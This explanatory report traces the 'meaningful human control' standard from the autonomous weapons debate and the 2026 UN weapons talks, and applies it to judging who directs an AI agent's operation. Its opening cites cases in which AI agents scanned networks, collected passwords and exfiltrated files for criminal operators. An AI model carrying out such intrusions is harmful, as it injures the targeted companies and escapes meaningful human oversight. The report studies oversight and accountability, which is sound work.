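# Meaningful human control: what the autonomous weapons debate offers for judging who directs an AI-run operation

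## Where the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from and what it demands

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging machines that use force. It requires people to have substantial control over a weapon's attacks, which means more than pressing a button whenever a computer prompts them. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013 in an argument about autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Diplomats, lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have since debated what the standard requires. Their criteria can also help judge who directs an AI-run operation outside war.

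A person picks a company, gives an AI system tools and an instruction to break in, and leaves. The system scans the network, finds a weak point, collects passwords and copies files, which the person later returns to review. An investigator, a court or the firm that supplies the AI must then decide whether that person directed the operation or only started it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations of this kind that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while the humans "remained in the loop by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration" (the removal of stolen data). Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common the pattern is, but they raise the question of whether choosing a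 target at the start and reviewing the results at the end amounts to directing what happened in between.

### Agents, operators and loops

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no instruction between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

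Definitions of "agent" vary between fields, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, set criteria for inclusion rather than choosing one definition. A system had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, break a high-level aim into subgoals, change things in the world as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions. The survey also borrowed a scale of autonomy based on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. On this view autonomy comes in degrees, so calling a system an agent does not show how much its user did.

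A delegated operation is a multi-step activity that a person starts and an AI agent largely carries out. Most are harmless. One with a harmful or criminal purpose is agentic misuse, a term investigators already use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applies it to patterns such as long chains of unsupervised steps and an AI choosing where in a network to go next. The operator is the person or group that sets the agent to work. Writers on weapons also use "operator" for the soldier at the controls, so this report calls that soldier the "commander" or "user".

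The loop is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, distinguishes three positions. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while someone who can override it watches. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and uses force with no human input. An operator is therefore in the loop if the agent waits for consent before each break-in, and out of it if the agent works through the night while the operator sleeps. By this measure, Anthropic's use of "in the loop" is generous, since someone who names a target and later reads the results may have neither given a command nor watched in between.

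The categories also overlap in the weapons field, so a person's place in the loop is a poor measure of that person's control. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons counts human-supervised weapons among them. Human Rights Watch treated a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but thought an override was worthless if the person using it was "a rubber stamp".

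### The attack as a unit of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, is a set of rules that limits the effects of armed conflict. It protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting and, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains, restricts the means and methods of warfare. Many of its rules apply to individual attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. According to the Red Cross commentary, cited in the Case Matrix Network's digest of war-crimes law, the word is a technical term for a specific military operation limited in time and place. One attack may include several strikes, as when gunners shell a group of armoured vehicles.

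Commanders' legal duties apply to each attack separately. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods with care for civilians, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective. The same person must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For example, a school can be a lawful target while soldiers are using it as a gun position, then be a protected building a week later because they have left.

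In computer security, "attack" can mean almost any hostile act against a system. Its meaning in international humanitarian law is narrower and excludes peacetime fraud. Many of the rules that protect civilians in war depend on whether a cyber operation counts as an attack in this legal sense, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in an online guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

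### From "human control" to "meaningful human control"

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This was hard to reconcile with doctrine the Ministry of Defence had published in 2011, which described a drone that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, and this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

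Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) compared the pledge with the doctrine. (The group shares its name with the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons.) The phrase "human control" ruled out little. Nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some mission parameters, which are advance limits on its targets, area, duration and number of engagements. If setting those were enough, every conceivable weapon would pass. Article 36 argued that setting parameters was clearly not enough, and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

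The paper listed three minimum requirements. Those planning an attack need adequate information about the target, the setting and the likely effects; a human must start the attack by a positive action; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The words "individual attacks" mean that these requirements apply to each attack, which is the unit the law uses. Article 36 allowed that a single attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

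Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, later reduced the reasoning to two premises in a background paper that Article 36 issued in April 2016 for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's signal, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

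Few would dispute the first premise. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, Article 36's November 2013 memo to diplomats, gives the example of a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back. The group expected no state to defend it. Most of the argument depends on the second premise. The same memo describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop by any definition, because nothing happens until they press the button. They could refuse, but they have no basis for deciding when they should. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that, as a baseline, control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

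Most real weapons fall between the two premises. The 2013 memo gives the example of sensor-fused artillery shells. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then look for an object that fits a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the shell strikes the first match. After launch, the commander has no say over which object it hits. Article 36 asked the states that own such shells to explain how they keep them under control, but did not declare the shells unacceptable. It reasoned that a government unable to answer for its existing weapons could hardly vouch for future ones.

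The group deliberately left "meaningful" undefined. Moyes described the word as a marker that the necessary form of control still needs defining, and the concept as a space for negotiation. He thought critics who called the word vague had missed the point, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are just as vague until somebody spells out the control they require. He preferred "meaningful" because it is general, while "appropriate" depends on context, and because it rests on a principle, while "effective" is about results. He also thought it suggested human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper co-written with Moyes, the political scientist Heather Roff acknowledged that where to draw the line is a political choice. This approach is sensible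 for starting negotiations but less useful for judging a particular case, because it lists things to examine without setting a standard for how much control is enough.

### The four elements of 2016

The four elements that Moyes's paper lists are more useful than the word "meaningful." They add up to more or less control in a given setting.

The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users should know how it will respond. It should seldom fail, and when it does, it should not cause the outcomes they want to avoid. The people who actually use it should be able to understand how it works. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that Article 36 discussed in a May 2014 memo, illustrates this. Its radar compares objects with a stored target signature and rejects those that do not match, and the missile destroys itself if it never finds a match, so a commander can foresee what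 will happen in either case. For transparency, Roff and Moyes also asked that users be able to question a system about its goals, its subgoals and the reasoning behind its actions. This requirement is much harder to meet for a machine that forms subgoals as it operates than for a missile with one stored signature.

Meaningful human control also requires accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context of use. Article 36 gives the example of a school bus. A shell that searches for engine heat may pick out a tractor, a lorry or a bus, because heat is only a proxy for the commander's intended target. The commander therefore has to know all three things: what the attack is meant to achieve and avoid, that the shell detects heat, and whether a bus is likely to be on that road. In 2014, Article 36 found that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects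 might match the target profiles of such weapons. Moyes added that the knowledge may come from many people and instruments, but at some point it has to come together in one informed judgement.

Judgement and action must also be timely, with some potential to intervene. A human should start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still accurate, and a system that runs for a long time may need someone able to stop it. Brimstone's ability to pick targets by itself did not suit the conflict in Afghanistan, according to research from the Peace Research Institute Oslo that Article 36 cited. The rules of engagement required a human to monitor each engagement until impact, and the weapon's users added mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice. Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake,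 and accepted that another system or process might intervene in a human's place. That is practical, since some machines act faster than any person can. But it fits poorly with the second premise, because an automatic cut-out can halt a weapon without giving the person at the fire button any of the awareness they lacked.

The last element is accountability. If the shell does hit a school bus, an inquiry would probably begin with the commander, who used the available information to decide where and when to use the weapon. It might move on to the manufacturer if a sensor malfunctioned, or to the intelligence staff if they had reported the road empty. Article 36 wanted accountability structures that cover all of them. Roff and Moyes argue that such structures also affect conduct beforehand, because people who expect consequences adjust their behavior. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful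 Human Control*, a Human Rights Watch memo from the same year, argues that control in turn makes it possible to hold anyone responsible, because a commander who lacked meaningful control over a weapon would escape liability for what it did.

This is circular, since accountability is part of control and control is a condition of accountability. That need not be a problem for an army, which can insist on both. But accountability differs in kind from the other three elements. It concerns what institutions do to a person afterwards, while the others concern what the person knows and can do and how the machine behaves.

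### Larger areas, longer runs, and whom the law addresses

The 2016 paper sets no threshold for any element, but it offers a way to rank cases. Moyes treats control as the means by which a commander turns an intention into an outcome. This requires the commander to predict how the technology will interact with the place where it operates. The commander can know less about a larger place, and the place changes more the longer the weapon runs, as people and vehicles come and go. The commander's own intention may also change after launch. So between two environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less predictability and less control. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a later paper on military robots, traces the whole concept to concern about weapons that range over a wide area for long periods without a human supervisor.

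The condition about complexity matters because a commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a small area on land. The word "independent" matters too, because a weapon that reports back and waits for orders is not running independently, however long it has been in the air. Within those limits the argument holds up, and it does not depend on how clever the machine is. Moyes illustrated it with a group of fighting vehicles. If they stand in a bounded area that the commander knows about, one decision to strike them all may be reasonable. As the same vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about what surrounds each one, until no informed legal judgement is possible. Moyes conceded that neither the law nor his list can determine exactly where that point is.

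His other argument is that the law binds people, and that machines do not apply legal rules. He therefore thought diplomats were mistaken to ask, as they often do, whether an autonomous weapon will be able to follow the law. A weapon programmed to strike certain heat patterns runs a process, and the commander has to anticipate that process when judging whether the planned attack is lawful. Moyes cited the lawyer Marco Sassòli: "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". It follows that a machine may not choose its own military objective or move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement, and that nobody may get round this by stretching the definition of a single attack. Better software would not change the conclusion, for a reason Article 36 had given in 2013. The rule for weighing civilian harm against military advantage has no fixed tipping point,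 so applying it takes a moral judgement as well as any calculation that engineers could test and certify.

The argument about area and duration is a factual claim about what a person can know and foresee, and it should hold for a hacking tool as well as for a shell. The argument about the law's addressees concerns who ought to decide and doesn't establish who did. Article 36 noted in both 2013 and 2014 that civilian applications of autonomous technology were not its concern, but others have applied the concept to them anyway. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), for example, extends it to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance, all fields in which the person in charge is supposed to want a safe and lawful result.

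Article 36 wrote its test for lawful armed forces, whose commanders have a duty not to launch attacks they cannot meaningfully control. A criminal should not carry out the operation at all, however well controlled it is, so using the test to decide whether that criminal directed an AI agent needs a separate justification.

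## What governments at the UN weapons talks accepted, changed and refused

Governments have argued about human control of weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In September 2026 they agreed on provisions for autonomous weapons, including a requirement for human judgement. To reach agreement, they cut several provisions that bear directly on whether a person controls a machine. The agreed provisions are not legally binding.

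### From expert meetings to a rolling text

In 2013 the member states asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's page on the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Moyes wrote his paper on the four elements for the 2016 meeting. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. The group is in practice a meeting of national delegations rather than a panel of specialists, as its name suggests, and the ICRC and campaigners also take part.

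In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. It affirmed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles allow the interaction between humans and machines to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government could accept them without committing itself to any particular amount of control.

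The talks became more specific after 2023, when the member states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates would draft provisions first and decide later whether to put them in a treaty. In 2024 the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he kept revising as delegations commented. The Chair recalled that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting.

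Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), contains a full set of control provisions. The whole text was provisional, and no part of it would count as agreed until there was consensus on all of it.

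The draft's central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" if the use and effects of these weapons are to comply with international law, and IHL in particular. Campaigners had wanted it to say "meaningful human control". Article 36 based its case for control on what people find unacceptable, whereas the draft treats control as a means of obeying the law, so the amount needed depends on what the law requires in the circumstances. A government that trusted its software to comply could argue that very little control was needed.

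The draft lists five measures states should use to secure this judgement and control, without ruling out others. One is a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, with due regard for ethical considerations. This gives the legal judgement to a person, as Moyes thought it should, but the draft does not specify how long before the strike that person may make it.

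Under another measure, which turns Moyes's argument about area and duration into limits, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. States can help them by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack only radar vehicles in one valley for two hours, and to strike only once. The limits on target, place and time help the commander predict what the drone will hit. If that prediction is wrong, the limit of one strike prevents the drone from repeating the mistake.

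Such limits do little if the weapon can change them, so the draft includes a rule that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone sent to find radar vehicles would break this rule if it learned in flight to treat any lorry with an aerial as one. The word "significantly" allows small adjustments, but the draft gives no way to tell them from large ones.

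States should also ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" give it a mechanism that makes it destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a weapon nobody can deactivate still qualifies if it disarms itself after a set time. Roff and Moyes had accepted much the same replacement of a human process with an automatic one.

The last measure confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasoning. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature, and will very probably still be one when the weapon arrives. A civilian bus carrying troops is one only because of that use, and may be back in civilian service before the strike. A commander who cannot check the target again is therefore safer with targets whose status doesn't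 change. By the summer of 2026 this restriction was no longer in the draft, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

The December draft also covers training for the people who work with the weapon, understandable interfaces for them, and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Most of these measures are things states "should" do, whereas the draft's prohibitions, such as the one on inherently indiscriminate weapons, are absolute.

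Under the draft's definition, a weapon system is still autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. This point matters well beyond the military. Article 36 had made a similar argument in 2013. The adopted report kept the point, though the Chair recorded a separate understanding for a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves.

### What the adopted report left out

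The group's final session opened on 31 August 2026. The text was still unfinished on Friday 4 September. An automatic United Nations transcript of that afternoon shows the Chair recommending that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline. The report is dated Friday, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday.

Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down". According to the organization, certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. The report also narrowed the relevant law from international law in general to international humanitarian law. The Chair's summary refers a little more broadly to "international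 law applicable in armed conflict", but it also ties the requirement to war.

The South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared the published report with the Chair's draft of June 2026 and found further cuts. According to its article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), delegates removed the limit on the number of engagements and the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The article also lists the rule against changing mission parameters without a human as deleted, but that is less certain. A few hours before adoption, Turkey put on record that it read paragraph 36(d) as not precluding autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Either delegates cut the rule that evening, or a weaker version of it survived.

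According to the magazine's account of the debate, Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct them later, and predictability as reliably anticipating its behaviour in foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was seeking absolute predictability. The terms were removed despite these definitions and Pakistan's reply.

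Italy had defended them on the grounds that people who understand how a system reaches its results can spot biases and prevent unintended engagements. Moon A-young of PEACEMOMO, a peace group that watched the session in Geneva, thought the deletion would make it harder to work out what went wrong after an accident. The ICRC had warned beforehand that requirements for testing and predictability were "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". Moyes had likewise included predictability in the first of his elements.

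The ban on unforeseeable effects provoked a more serious legal argument. Israel maintained that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm using the information available before an attack, but does not require knowing a weapon's effects in advance, since unexpected things happen constantly in battle. The United States opposed the ban because it duplicated a clause that already required lawful use. Austria found the concerns hard to understand, given that the ban had stood in the draft for a long time without objection and reflected existing law. The Israeli and American arguments are hard to reconcile, because a ban that only repeated the law could not also go beyond it. Israel's point does limit what a test of control can require, though. Nobody foresees everything a weapon will do, so even ordinary artillery would fail a test that demanded complete foresight.

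The definition of an autonomous weapon also changed. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. The adopted report covers a combination "operating together" that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system. The Chair told delegates that the meaning was the same, but Aurel Sari doubts it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Sari describes a network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another component validates it and another fires, with roles changing as circumstances change. The looser wording could cover the whole network, and nobody could say in advance exactly which parts made up the weapon. That would make it harder to say what its commander ought to have understood.

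### "Control and human judgement"

One of the sharpest disputes was about word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", but the adopted text requires "control and human judgement". Turkey used the new order in its statement before adoption, and the Chair used it when presenting the report the following week. Bonnie Docherty had anticipated the change in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session on 1 September that asked states to link the word "human" to both nouns.

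Pakistan had proposed definitions of the two terms a year earlier, according to a summary in Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to carry out those decisions by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target. Someone who sets where a weapon can operate and for how long is therefore exercising control.

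These definitions separate judgement from control, which Article 36's phrase combines, and a person can have either without the other. A legal adviser who watches a live video feed but has no link to the weapon can judge what is happening but cannot control it. Article 36's person at the fire button has control but no basis for judgement.

Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to keep the older word order. They worried that if "human" applied only to "judgement", a machine could exercise control by itself, and a timer or a software boundary might then satisfy the requirement. The danger is real, but the older draft had not excluded it either, since it already accepted self-deactivation as a way of ensuring *human* control. A lawyer could still read human control into the new phrase, because it would be odd to require human judgement about an attack and leave no human able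 to act on it. But the lawyer would have to argue for a requirement that the old wording stated.

The new order brings the text closer to American policy, and Hankyoreh 21 attributes the removal of "human control" to the United States and others. The Defense Department first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not mention control. It also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and setting. Moyes disliked that flexibility.

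### Why governments disagree

The arguments about wording reflect a disagreement over whether existing law is enough. Russia, the United States and others have argued that it is, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (August 2026).

Russia set out its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It considers international law fully applicable to weapons that use AI, sees no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions, and expects such weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It also described human control over how these weapons function as an important element in complying with IHL, but said each state should choose the specific forms and methods. Russia thus accepts the principle that campaigners care about but rejects any common standard for applying it, which would leave outsiders with no way to check a government's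 decision about what counts as control.

Turkey joined the consensus with more detailed reservations. It understood the references to control and human judgement as setting no legal standard beyond existing IHL and as not requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This was partly because Turkey never joined Additional Protocol I and did not want the word "must" in a consensus report to turn that treaty's rules into obligations for states outside it. Turkey also objected in advance to any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data. The criteria set out by the campaign group Article 36 never required constant control either, so Turkey's reservation on that point challenges campaigners less than it appears to.

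Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria told the preparatory meeting that it wanted legal clarity instead of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", a direct answer to Russia. In a United Nations transcript of the debate on paragraph 36, another delegation argued for keeping human control in the text because the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate harm require human reasoning, and because a court needs to know who controlled an autonomous weapon to decide who is responsible when it breaks the law. It preferred the original paragraph but said it would be flexible.

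The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". The ICRC accepted the summer draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted a treaty to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence triggers, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, since wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected and a sensor may not recognise them. It also fears that these weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Its proposals go beyond human control, because they would take some decisions away from even well-informed commanders.

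China and Britain took less definite positions in September. Both welcomed the consensus report and looked forward to a new mandate, but neither said whether the eventual rules should be legally binding.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, a meeting held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that IHL already governed the technology. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks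 aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

The conference agreed a compromise after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a significant step forward, since the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate unattainable. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people might see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate is firmer than the old one in that the group will now work on an instrument,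 where it had previously worked on "elements" of one.

### How much weight the text can bear

Russia, the United States and Israel joined Austria and Brazil in accepting the September report by consensus, so anyone who uses its requirement of human judgement as a criterion can fairly claim that governments with opposed interests recognise it. The report's omissions carry much less weight, because a single objection was enough to remove a provision, and the recorded objections were mostly that a term was unclear or a clause redundant. Hardly anyone argued that it makes no difference whether a commander can predict a weapon's behaviour. An investigator may still ask about predictability or traceability, but should base the question on the arguments of Italy, the ICRC and Moyes, not on an agreement between states.

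The report also imposes no obligations, though existing IHL binds states whatever happens to the text. The group recommended that states endorse the report's elements without prejudice to future discussions, and Turkey's statement shows how a government can join a consensus while recording that it has taken on no new duties.

The provisions are also written for states, which command armies and can order training, legal reviews and a chain of command. A fraudster with an AI agent has none of these and has no duty to report to anyone. Other measures concern the operation itself, such as who set its limits, whether the system could change them and whether someone could stop it. An investigator can look for evidence of these in a criminal's records as well as an army's. But the drafters wrote them as precautions for a government to take beforehand. They did not rank the measures or settle how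 many a commander can neglect before control is lost, so anyone who uses the list to judge a past operation will have to rank them and set that threshold.

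## Objections to the concept and attempts to make it precise

Scholars have been trying to define that threshold for more than a decade. Some doubt that anyone can or should say precisely what "meaningful human control" requires. Others have turned the phrase into tests. An investigator can rely on such a test if two judges who agree about the facts of a case would also agree on whether a human was in control. Some of the proposed tests come much closer to that than others.

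### Agreement that hides disagreement

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) imagines three states that all endorse the principle. State X believes a human must approve every action the weapon takes. State Y is satisfied if an operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming is control enough. All three can vote for the same text and then build quite different weapons. According to a report that Crootof cites, an American delegate expressed a view like State Z's in 2014, implying that humans would of course control autonomous weapons because they are responsible for programming them.

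The later talks support this. Turkey accepted the words "control and human judgement" in September 2026 while recording that they added nothing to existing law. But Crootof still wants to keep the principle. States find it easier to agree on a loose idea first and define it later, and weapons law already works this way. It forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" or that cause "unnecessary suffering", and neither phrase settles borderline cases. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that its "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not.

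To limit the vagueness, Crootof proposes treating existing law as a floor. Attackers must already distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and no reading of "control" may weaken those duties. A commander might, for example, have to choose between sending a piloted bomber and firing a precision-guided munition from a distance. The bomber keeps a human closer to the final act, but the guided weapon will often put fewer soldiers at risk and do less damage around the target. A rule that valued control above everything else would favour the bomber, and Crootof would reject it.

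The floor rules out bad readings of the principle but does not supply a good one. Two judges could agree that a strike was lawful and still disagree about whether the commander controlled it. The floor also has no counterpart in a fraud case, because there is no lawful way to commit fraud.

Crootof also doubts that control guarantees accountability, as Human Rights Watch had hoped it would. A trained operator might make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and the weapon might still do something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. Everyone would know who was in charge, but international criminal law punishes wilful acts, and nobody would have acted wilfully. Crootof proposes a separate system of "war torts" under which states would pay for such harm.

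Other critics object to the word "meaningful". Article 36 fairly replies that every alternative leaves the amount of control just as open. The drafters in Geneva preferred "context-appropriate" but still had to argue about the amount.

A more useful correction is to specify what the human should control. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out that Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but that people had begun to repeat the phrase without those words. Some then took it to mean control over the weapon, and others control over its "critical functions", such as selecting a target. Two judges who have not settled what the human should control are answering different questions, so they may disagree even if they understand "meaningful" in the same way.

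### Accepted weapons and long planning chains

Strict definitions can also condemn weapons that nobody has thought objectionable, as Horowitz and Scharre argued in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They mainly criticized a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, which required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to suspend an attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. A standard that rules out most of the history of warfare does not help show what autonomy has changed.

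They looked instead at how people control weapons now. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, and releases a missile that steers itself. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles without a human approving each shot. People set the rules for using these systems, switch them on, watch them and can switch them off. In both cases the human does more than press a button when a light comes on. The pilot judges whether to fire by combining the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation.

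Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control from this survey. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. And the weapon's makers design and test it, and its users train with it, so that they can control it effectively. The list does not require that anyone be able to call off the attack, so a missile that nobody can recall passes if the person who fires it understands how it will behave.

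The objection defeats the robot arms group's wording but has little force against Article 36, which asked only for "adequate" information, the word Horowitz and Scharre themselves preferred. Their appeal to accepted practice is limited because long acceptance of a type of weapon doesn't prove that its users controlled it well. In a footnote, they cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003 and killed the pilots, as a real example of a machine's error for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

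Crootof predicted that under this definition states would just argue over the meaning of "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead. This is partly right, because two judges would agree about the person with the light bulb and about a well-briefed pilot, but would often disagree about someone who had read half the manual. But the definition requires enough information to judge whether the act is lawful, so the judges would at least be looking for the same evidence.

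In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof compared the concept with how armed forces operate and concluded that it is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Control over a strike is spread across a long planning process, so anyone who studies only the last operator will wrongly conclude that people decided very little. In a strike on a fixed target that Horowitz and Scharre describe, lawyers, staff officers and commanders identify the target and authorise the attack. The pilot who then delivers the bomb may have had no part in choosing where it lands.

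The Dutch government concluded that commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), accept this for targets that planners know about and can map in advance, but not for targets that turn up during a mission. They give the example of the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle over an area for up to nine hours and attack the enemy radars it finds. In that time the enemy can move a radar from empty ground to the edge of a school. The planners may have been careful, but their information is now out of date, and the weapon can attack without further approval from them.

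So Ekelhof is right about where to look for human decisions, but that does not mean early decisions are enough. An air force's planning chain also differs from an AI agent's. A pilot who relies on a targeting officer is relying on a person who made a judgement and can answer for it. When an agent carries out the intermediate steps, the work is just as widely spread, but there may not be a person at each step.

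### Tracking and tracing

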